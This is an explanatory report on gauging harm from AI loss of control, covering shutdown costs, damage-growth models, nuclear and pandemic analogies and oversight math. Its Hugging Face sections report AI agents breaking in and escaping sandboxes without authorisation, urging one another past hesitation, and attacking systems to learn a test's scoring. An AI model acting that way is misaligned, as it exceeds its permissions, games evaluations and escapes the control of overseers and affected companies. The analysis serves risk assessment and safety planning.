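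| A worldwide system, with an internet shutdown | $100 trillion | 20% | $5 trillion | 25% |
| The same worldwide system, with electromagnetic pulses | $100 trillion | 10% | $30 trillion | More than 100%, so never worthwhile |

The AI system in the second row is just as dangerous as the one in the first, but officials would need to be about 50 times as confident before turning it off. They might spend days gathering evidence while the harm continued. A high collateral cost can therefore increase the eventual harm by delaying the response, even though it doesn't measure the threat itself. The last row reflects Vermeer's concern that the pulses could hurt people more than the AI system would.

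The calculation counts all losses in money and gives no extra weight to disasters that people cannot recover from. Someone who thinks preventing extinction deserves special priority would accept more collateral damage from a shutdown. They would still have to consider whether it would work, because a failed shutdown that did great damage could leave people less able to try anything else.

The collateral cost also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI system from removing the threat. If people restore the network or the power before finding every dormant copy, the system can start again. A shutdown that costs $50 million a day reaches the $500 million in the table after ten days, and a search for dormant copies could take much longer.

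For AI accidents, Gruetzemacher favours automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. A false alarm then does little harm, so a circuit breaker can act on weak evidence. Against an AI system that deliberately undermines control and adapts to each countermeasure, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps, up to shutting down critical infrastructure.

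He also proposes reducing the collateral damage of a shutdown in advance by making supplies of food, medicine and electricity more resilient, because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect people to cope. Businesses can prepare too. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to have a plan. If a hospital can manage its appointments on paper for a week, turning off an AI system causes less disruption, although the system is just as dangerous.

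## How damage grows before a system is stopped

Shutting down an uncontrolled AI system prevents only the harm it hasn't done yet, so the total damage depends on how fast the damage grows and how long people take to stop the system. A simple model can combine the two, but only as an illustration, because nobody knows the right numbers for a serious loss of control.

### Stopping time

Stopping time, T, runs from the start of harmful action until the action ends. It has three parts:

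T = detection time + decision time + execution time

The detection stage ends when someone notices the problem, the decision stage ends when someone with authority orders a response, and the execution stage ends when the response works. Gruetzemacher puts a separate verification step between detection and response, but the three-stage model includes verification in the decision stage because people usually check an alarm before acting on it.

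If a system does damage at a steady rate, the total is the rate multiplied by T, the time until people stop it. An AI system that steals $10,000 an hour takes $240,000 if people stop it after 24 hours and $720,000 if they stop it after 72.

Some damage speeds itself up. An AI system might take over computers and use them to attack more computers, for example. If the total damage doubles every d hours, then

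damage when stopped = initial damage × 2^(T/d)

If damage doubles every six hours, it grows to 16 times its initial size after 24 hours (four doublings) and 4,096 times after 72 hours (12 doublings). Taking three times as long to respond therefore makes the damage 256 times as large.

Stopping a system slightly sooner prevents a much larger share of the damage when the damage keeps doubling than when it accumulates at a constant rate. Stopping after 66 hours instead of 72 reduces steady damage by 8 percent, but it halves damage that doubles every six hours. The reduction is the same whether the company detects the problem six hours sooner or takes six hours less to find someone with the authority to order a shutdown.

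Only the ratio of T to d matters in the formula, so if a faster AI system cut the doubling time from six hours to 36 minutes, people would have to respond in 7.2 hours instead of 72 to keep the damage the same. They might manage this with automatic monitoring, but probably not if a committee had to meet first.

Forecasts from this formula are extremely sensitive to the doubling time. If damage doubles every six hours, it reaches 4,096 times the initial amount after 72 hours. With a doubling time of 12 hours it reaches only 64 times the initial amount, and with three hours it reaches nearly 17 million times. A forecast of 4,096 times therefore needs good evidence for a six-hour doubling time, which may not exist for a new kind of AI system.

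### When the targets run out

Doubling can't continue forever, because the system eventually runs out of things to damage. Suppose that an AI system starts with 10 hacked computers and that only 2,000 computers have the weakness it exploits.

| Stopping time | Computers hacked at a steady 10 every six hours | Computers hacked if the total doubles every six hours | The same doubling with only 2,000 vulnerable computers |
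|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 24 hours | 50 | 160 | 160 |
| 48 hours | 90 | 2,560 | 2,000 |
| 72 hours | 130 | 40,960 | 2,000 |

The ceiling makes no difference in the first 24 hours, but by 72 hours a forecast that leaves it out is about 20 times too high. Stopping the system after 60 hours instead of 72 would prevent three-quarters of the damage if there were no ceiling, but with the ceiling it would prevent none, because the system runs out of targets after about 46 hours. Defenders would need to act within the first two days, and after that their effort would go to repairs.

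Real growth usually slows before it reaches the ceiling, because more and more attacks hit computers that the system has already taken over. If K is the number of vulnerable computers and N the number hacked at the start, a standard formula for this is

computers hacked = K ÷ (1 + (K/N − 1) × 2^(−T/d))

The model gives about 149 computers after 24 hours, 1,125 after 48 and 1,907 after 72. Early growth looks almost exactly like unlimited doubling, so no one can tell from early data where the ceiling is.

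Something similar happened in July 2026 among the OpenAI agents that later broke into Hugging Face. One agent started a message board without OpenAI's authorisation, and more than 50 agents found it within a few hours, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If "a few hours" means four, and the number of agents on the board had kept growing 50-fold every four hours, it would have reached about 16 billion within a day. About 1,200 had joined by the end of July 13, five days later. OpenAI had launched only tens of thousands of agents, and most of those that looked for the board were stuck on impossible tasks.

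The limit on growth can also rise, as it did when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11 and participation in the message board grew again. Likewise, an AI system that can discover new security flaws may find more targets after it has used up the old ones, whereas an ordinary computer worm can use only the flaws its author gave it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, shows how quickly faulty software can do damage before it is stopped, although the software was not an AI system. On August 1, it sent millions of orders to the market while processing just 212 customer orders, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, which regulates US stock markets. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in the roughly 45 minutes before the software was stopped, and eventually lost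 over $460 million on the positions it had accidentally built up.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If the damage grew steadily at that rate, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $50 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. Knight's loss overstates the harm to everyone else, since some other traders got better prices than they otherwise would have, while others got worse ones.

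Most of the 45 minutes seems to have been decision time. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to make the same error as the eighth. The simple model leaves out the possibility that people's response increases the rate of damage.

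Knight could have avoided the loss entirely. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent employees 97 e-mails about the error, but employees generally didn't read such messages. Someone who understood the first e-mail would have had 89 minutes to act before the market opened.

An automatic limit might have worked even without the e-mails. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, too fast for any employee to respond but not for a computer.

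### The stopping time at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to time, because OpenAI's agents did several unauthorised things over more than two months. The agents in the break-in were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The table lists the episodes separately, based mainly on OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, and includes Knight Capital for comparison.

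| Episode | Onset | Detection | Number of agents | Systems reached | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | August 1, 9:30 a.m. | Staff saw the positions when the market opened | None | Market in 154 stocks | Over $460 million |
| First message board and internet access | May 12 to 26 | Late May, by one OpenAI team | Not public | OpenAI's software package server and the internet | None known |
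| Takeover of the package server | June 26 | June 27, though OpenAI took the server offline only on July 5 | Not public | The package server | An outage; cost not public |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 16 at Hugging Face, July 20 at OpenAI | About 700 | 41 dataset server workers and several computing clusters | Private data and code copied; cost not public |
| Attack on OpenAI's research systems | July 9 | July 19 | Not public | A research cluster and its stored credentials | OpenAI rebuilt the cluster; cost not public |

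OpenAI took much longer to detect the break-in than the agents took to carry it out. Hugging Face says the agents spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its systems. About eight days after the break-in began, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. The break-in had ended a week earlier, partly because Hugging Face responded and partly because many of the agents' test runs ended on July 12. METR could not establish why so many runs ended then.

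Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that AI-assisted monitoring had found the intrusion earlier that week. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Its staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions in hours, a job they said would usually take days. Commercial AI models refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands, so the staff had to use a model they could run on their own computers.

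If the count starts earlier, OpenAI appears to have noticed the problem quickly but been slow to decide what to do about it. Agents first reached the internet without permission by May 26, and an OpenAI team noticed around then. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to agents taking ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. The managers who led the response to the outage in July did not understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The period from May 26 to July 20 lasted 55 days. OpenAI later built a kill switch that works in 35 seconds, but such a switch would have shortened that period only if someone had decided to use it.

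The end of the incident is unclear too. OpenAI blocked the test on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work using the main model's family. It then found another version of the model still running and shut it down on July 29. Some of what the original agents left behind also remained after they were stopped, and on July 19 agents using a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator access. Anyone measuring T therefore has to choose both a beginning and an end, and reasonable choices for this incident give values from a few days to more than two months.

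### Deciding what kind of attack it is

Decisions can be slow because the right response depends on who is attacking. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four exercises in which participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI system or someone else, so they wanted to identify the attacker first. If the damage doubled every six hours, it would grow 256-fold during a two-day investigation.

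Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt damaged machines without knowing whose agents were responsible. Defenders can usually protect their own systems this way, but a government considering military retaliation or a national network shutdown has much more to lose from blaming the wrong party. Identifying the attacker may also be the only way to stop an AI system at its source. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers, but only OpenAI could shut down the model.

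### Many agents, little known damage

As with Amodei's imaginary country, the harm a group of AI agents does depends less on the group's size than on what its members do. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents mostly searched for ways to pass a test, and the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to hacking tests. Knight Capital lost over $460 million from a fault that began on one server, because its software traded with real money every time it acted.

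METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Many had already found the answer needed to pass, but they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of this effort improved their scores.

The numbers of agents and actions are probably a little too low. METR says its data lacked a small part of the relevant communication, and it used AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The investigation also excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. These gaps leave some doubt about what happened, but damage to Hugging Face on the scale of Knight's loss is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because Hugging Face examined its own systems separately.

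An incident's realised harm is the damage it caused, including the cost of cleaning up, and its potential harm is the damage that the same access could have allowed. For Hugging Face, the potential harm was much larger, because the agents obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, and administrator-level access to a computing cluster. They also changed a private code repository and proposed adding their change to the main code, but someone closed the proposal without accepting it. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software.

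Many developers download models and software from Hugging Face, so an attacker who wanted to cause harm might have used this access to reach their computers. The attacker might also have been able to delete data or demand a ransom. An estimate based only on the five datasets would leave out these potential harms.

### How to score a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. People disagree about how seriously to treat near misses, and the Hugging Face break-in has become the main example for AI.

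Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. On this view, the damage was limited partly because agents with such a narrow goal had little reason to destroy anything.

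Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, takes the incident much more seriously. Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, she calls it a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thinks the break-in would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had done it. He compares it with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. The worm was far less capable than OpenAI's agents, but it disrupted other people's computers more.

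The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether the agents' caution should count as a safeguard. The transcripts are a reason not to rely on it. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but gave its goal as a reason to continue. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and a fellow agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. The agents had some restraint, but it gave way easily, and nobody outside the group enforced it.

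Potential harm is also easy to exaggerate. An administrator at Hugging Face could presumably do a lot of damage on any working day, but people don't call each uneventful day a near miss. Scoring an incident by its potential harm requires estimating how likely the worse outcomes were. One way to account for that likelihood is to score the incident by its risk, the average damage over many similar incidents.

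Suppose that 95 of every 100 similar break-ins cost $2 million to clean up, four destroy data worth $200 million, and one spreads harmful software that does $20 billion of damage. The average is about $210 million, more than 100 times the usual cost, and nearly all of it comes from the worst case. If the worst case happened only once in 10,000 break-ins, the average would fall to about $12 million. Two people who agree on every fact about a break-in could therefore give scores that differ by a factor of 17 because they disagree about how likely the worst case was.

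Records of similar incidents could narrow the range, but only slowly. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If none of the 44 caused a disaster, and they were independent and equally dangerous, the chance of disaster in each could still have been as high as about 7 percent. At that rate, 44 cases in a row would pass without a disaster about one time in 20. Most of the cases were probably much less dangerous than the Hugging Face break-in, so they provide even less evidence about how often a break-in of that kind would cause a disaster.

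Realised harm is the right measure for deciding how much compensation Hugging Face deserves, but potential harm is more useful for deciding which safeguards to build, even though estimating it involves some guesswork. Knight Capital had its own warning in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the systems involved but did not consider whether other software might also send mistaken orders, and ten months later it lost about 60 times as much.

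OpenAI's first repairs in July 2026 were similarly narrow. After agents took over the package server, the company blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the server, which also erased their message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and by the end of the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

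## Nuclear war, pandemics and extinction as yardsticks

The score someone gives a near miss depends largely on the worst outcome they think it could have had. For AI, people often model that outcome on nuclear war or a pandemic. The best-known such comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories call for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

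### What the statement compares

The word "alongside" places AI among problems that deserve worldwide effort. It doesn't imply that AI would kill as many people as a nuclear war, or that the two are equally likely. A health ministry can make both cancer and measles a priority, even though cancer kills far more people in most countries. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 2 could both sign the statement.

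The sentence would make little sense as a claim that pandemics and extinction are equally harmful, since every pandemic so far has left most people alive. It also wouldn't make sense as a claim that they are equally likely, since the world has had several pandemics in the past century.

The Center for AI Safety's statement put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class of priority as nuclear war, but headlines treated this as a measurement of the risk. The center's own press release describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's headline was *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. The statement's more modest preamble said the aim was to "open up discussion", as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports. A sentence that hundreds of people with different views can sign suits that aim, but it can't also contain an estimate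 of the risk.

The three risks also overlap. In *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, Bova reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, listed bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics among the ways AI could cause a disaster. If an AI system designed and released such a weapon, anyone who added the three risks together would count the deaths twice, once under AI and once under pandemics.

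### Nuclear war, one quantity at a time

A comparison with nuclear war could concern at least five quantities besides explosive yield.

| Quantity | Nuclear war | Uncontrolled AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum deaths | Possibly billions, mostly from famine | Everyone, if the extinction scenarios are possible |
| Onset | About half an hour for a missile to cross between continents | Minutes to years, depending on what the system attacks |
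| Irreversibility | Deaths are permanent, while fallout and cold fade over years | Deaths are permanent, and the system may keep acting until people remove every copy |
| Number of actors | Nine countries have the weapons | Dozens of companies build advanced models, and many more people can run one |
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips, although finished models are easy to copy |

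"As bad as nuclear war" is a very loose measure of deaths. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion, over 20,000 times as many, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, but they can debate each step from fires to crops. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the claim that an uncontrolled AI system could kill everyone.

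The number of actors affects probability more than severity. Suppose each actor has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 9 percent with nine actors and about 40 percent with 51. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 while governments built two. They argue that this makes AI much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, and that the differences between the technologies matter more than the similarities.

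Klyman and Piliero still see one useful similarity between nuclear weapons and AI, since both need scarce physical inputs. Most countries can't enrich uranium, and few can make the chips that train advanced models. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes this similarity because smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips into China and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A thief would still need hardware to run a stolen model, but both articles agree that a finished model spreads far more easily than a bomb.

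AI Frontiers adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude one transforms its position, whereas AI becomes useful by degrees. AI's potential harm also varies with its capability. An old language model may be able to do very little, while an old atomic bomb can destroy a city centre, so no single size of disaster fits "AI" in general.

Most of these criticisms concern whether governments should copy nuclear policy. They don't show that the worst harm from AI would be smaller than that from nuclear weapons, and Klyman and Piliero themselves list catastrophic risk as something the two technologies share.

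*Today's AI Threat*, another article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also posted by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects to comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It recommends nuclear winter as a better model, because AI may disrupt many connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. Its examples are disinformation, polarisation and distrust, which are already happening. The comparison fits harms that pass through several steps before anyone dies. It also implies a larger harm, because on Xia's estimate nuclear winter would kill far more people than the explosions would, and disinformation has done nothing on that scale.

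Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear systems, has criticised AI leaders who invoke nuclear danger without accepting the kind of regulation that nuclear plants face, where operators have to demonstrate safety before they switch a reactor on. Her objection is partly about consistency, and a company could be inconsistent and still be right about the danger. But she is right to demand a demonstration, and that demand applies to claims that AI is safe as well as to claims that it could kill everyone.

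*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and defends it. Hatz argues that cases can be instructive even when they differ a lot. For example, the United States proposed in 1946 that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Researchers infer that rivals would also reject an AI treaty that locked in one country's advantage. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too. This is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help estimate deaths, because that requires the two cases to be similar in whatever causes the deaths.

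### Pandemics as a model of spread and delay

An escaped AI system is more like a pandemic than a bomb, because it can grow from a small beginning. Epidemiologists describe a pandemic's growth with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. For an AI system, R would be the average number of new copies each copy sets up before someone removes it.

Whether R is above or below 1 matters more than how many copies exist at the start. If R stays below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and

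total copies = starting copies ÷ (1 − R)

A hundred copies with an R of 0.9 would produce 1,000 copies in total, including the originals, and then die out. With an R of 1.1, the tenth generation after the originals would contain about 260 copies, and growth would continue until hardware ran out. Defenders can prevent this without stopping every attempt at copying. If R is 3, blocking a little over two-thirds of attempts would make the outbreak shrink.

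Pandemics also show why visible damage can understate a problem. Suppose a disease kills 1 in 100 of the people who catch it, always 20 days after infection, and that infections double every five days. When the hundredth person dies, the deaths reflect the roughly 10,000 people who had been infected 20 days earlier. Infections have since doubled four times, to about 160,000, so an official who looks only at deaths would think the outbreak was small. An AI system that stole passwords or left dormant copies of itself on other computers could create a similar delay, since neither the passwords nor the copies would do obvious damage until the system used them.

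Unlike an AI system, a virus can't plan to wait until investigators lose interest or to infect the epidemiologists first. But a virus can reproduce in billions of human bodies, while a frontier model needs scarce chips, and staff can often restore a computer from a backup. A reproduction number (R) estimated from last month's attacks might also be useless this month if the defenders or the AI system had changed tactics.

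If an AI system released an actual pathogen, the model would apply literally, but to the disease and not to the AI system.

### Conquerors and gorillas

Other comparisons involve two groups of unequal ability. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. People who worry about AI see this as evidence that a small group with better technology and strategy can defeat an empire of millions.

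Most of the army that Cortés led against the Aztec capital came from Indigenous peoples who opposed the Aztecs, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. This arguably makes the comparison more relevant to AI, because it suggests that a newcomer can win by exploiting divisions and using other people's strength. It also means the gap in technology explains less of the victory.

Some similar expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four survived. His men came from the same country as Cortés's soldiers, less than ten years later, with comparable weapons. Estimating the chance of conquest from Cortés alone means relying on a case picked because it succeeded. The conquistadors also arrived wanting gold and land, so their victories can't show whether a more capable group would want to conquer anyone.

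The comparison with gorillas involves a much larger gap. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2023 statement, calls this comparison the gorilla problem. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on people's decisions because people are more intelligent. If people built AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, they might end up in the gorillas' position.

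The intelligence gap between people and gorillas also doesn't determine what happens to the gorillas. Most gorilla populations have shrunk as people cleared forests and hunted them. But the mountain gorilla population has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to over 1,000, because governments and conservation groups protect them and tourists pay to see them. People are equally far ahead of both groups in intelligence, and the groups have fared differently because of what people want and how well they enforce it.

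The comparison shows that a powerful group can destroy a weaker one without hating it, since the people who cleared the forests mostly wanted farmland. But developers design AI systems, test them and choose what to reward them for, whereas gorillas did none of this to people. Developers may do these things badly, as Amodei fears, so this difference gives people a chance to affect the outcome but doesn't guarantee success.

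### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Nobody has rigorously calculated the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Some people therefore look to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists calculated whether their work could end the world.

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely, as he told Horgan (2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*). Emil Konopinski then made a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos, before Hiroshima according to Time's *The Work of Many Men*.

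Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report. It is a bounding argument, in which one sets the uncertain quantities to their worst plausible values and checks whether the disaster can still happen.

1. The physicists assumed that nitrogen fuses very easily. In their calculation, every sufficiently hard collision between two nuclei caused fusion, and each fusion released as much energy as the most productive of the likely reactions. Later measurements suggest that the true rate is at most about half what they assumed.

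2. They worked out where the energy would go. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes and can't keep the reaction going.

3. They divided the energy lost by the energy gained at each temperature and called the result a safety factor. The reaction could spread only if the factor fell below 1. At lower temperatures it was in the thousands. It fell as the air got hotter, but never below about 1.6.

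4. They asked whether a bomb could produce the most dangerous temperature, which was over 100 billion degrees Celsius, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun. The bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because the particles from the fusion would escape from a smaller one. Heating just the nuclei in that ball would take about a million times the energy of the Trinity test. At most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air in this way, so Trinity was really about a hundred million times too weak.

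5. They considered what would happen if a much larger bomb somehow started the reaction. In a large ball of hot air, radiation would hit more electrons on its way out and carry off extra energy from them, which would raise the safety factor again.

With a safety factor of 1.6, the burning air would lose 1.6 times as much energy as it produced. The bomb's energy could keep the reaction going for a moment, but the reaction could not produce enough energy to spread on its own.

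The low factor still worried the physicists. They could not rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they called for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, told Horgan that Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, and it reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that starting such a reaction would take a bomb of 200 million megatons, four million times the yield of the largest ever tested, and 20 times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

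In an independent argument, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished after his death, Bethe (2020) compared the air around a bomb with the inside of a star. Conditions in a star favour nuclear reactions much more, yet the sun would still need several million years to use up its carbon, while the air around a bomb cools in moments.

In July 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, repeated the popular version of this story in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", a petition about AI development. He wrote that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere but went ahead with a test anyway, and he feared that competition with China would lead AI developers to take "terribly excessive safety risks". The feared reaction was nuclear fusion of nitrogen, not burning of oxygen. More importantly, the physicists had investigated the danger and largely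 dismissed it before the test. Zhao may well be right about competition, but the Trinity test isn't an example of people knowingly risking the planet.

Some people did worry that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air. Wellerstein thinks that Bethe later played down the concerns of 1945. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but he later claimed it was impossible. Enrico Fermi took bets at Trinity on whether the air would ignite, although Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension.

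### Three in a million

The story's famous figure of "three in a million" comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to the passage, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly below that. The figure was therefore his limit for acceptable risk, and Nautilus also presents it that way. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

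No known calculation produced either number. The 1946 report gives a ratio of energies, 1.6, which can't be converted into odds of three in a million. When a professor repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In his 1991 interview with Horgan, Bethe said Compton had not seen the calculations.

Bethe's reply to the professor leaves out the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded about 15 megatons instead of the expected six because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. An error of that size in the rate of nitrogen fusion would have wiped out a safety margin of 1.6, but it would have made little difference to the conclusion because the bomb would still have been millions of times too weak to heat the air. Several separate reasons why the disaster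 could not happen gave much better protection than one precise number.

If Buck's account is accurate, Compton was also more cautious than people usually suppose. He told her it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending humanity, so a race now described as reckless may have included a leader who was prepared to lose it.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence, which he calls the Compton constant. According to PC Gamer, he has put the danger at 90 percent for a highly advanced AI. He hopes that if several companies had to calculate the constant, the results would create political pressure for safety measures.

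*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, explores one way to estimate it by studying whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. The researchers treat supervision as a contest and rate both sides with Elo scores, which are also used for chess players. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They measured how the scores change with general ability in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. They then modelled a chain in which a trusted system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next.

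A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a model leads to a Compton constant. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first supervisor, and that supervisors get a head start of h points because attacking is harder than checking. For a step with a capability gap of g points,

chance that supervision works = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((g − h)/400))

With a head start of 400 points, supervising the final system in a single step works 9 percent of the time. Splitting the gap into four steps raises the chance of success at each step to 76 percent, and all four succeed 33 percent of the time. With eight steps, each one is more likely to succeed, but there are more chances to fail, and the chance that all eight succeed falls to 27 percent.

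| Supervisor's head start | Best number of steps | Chance that every step works | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 3 | 7% | 93% |
| 400 points | 4 | 33% | 67% |
| 600 points | 4 | 68% | 32% |

The answer ranges from 32 to 93 percent depending on a head start that nobody has measured for a superintelligence. Engels and colleagues can measure it in games between existing models. Applying those results to much stronger systems assumes that the pattern continues and that a real attempt to escape control resembles the games. The calculation also treats failure at any step as final, although people might notice the failure and try again.

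The number would change with the model, the safeguards and the period covered, so it isn't a constant in the usual sense. A company could still use it to find out whether an extra supervisor was worth the cost, and if the company published its assumptions, other people could see which ones drove the result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends research of this kind, aimed at quantifying how likely each control strategy is to succeed. It also notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

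A high Compton constant can also accompany a low chance of extinction. People in the field use p(doom) for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. If the Compton constant, the chance of losing control, is 90 percent and losing control has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction is 9 percent. People who disagree about how likely a loss of control is to kill everyone could calculate the same Compton constant and expect very different numbers of deaths.

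Even an accurate probability would not settle how much risk is acceptable. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and the two family members in the back seat. Nearly everyone would refuse. Compton's supposed limit was over 3,000 times lower, even though he was considering it during a war against an enemy he thought might build the bomb first.

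### What could play the part of physics

The ignition argument worked because the physicists could make very pessimistic assumptions and still reach a reassuring answer. Nitrogen nuclei obey known laws, and their behavior doesn't adapt to defeat a calculation. A similarly pessimistic analyst of AI might assume that a system could carry out any plan it could think of, but that assumption sets no limit on the harm short of everyone's death.

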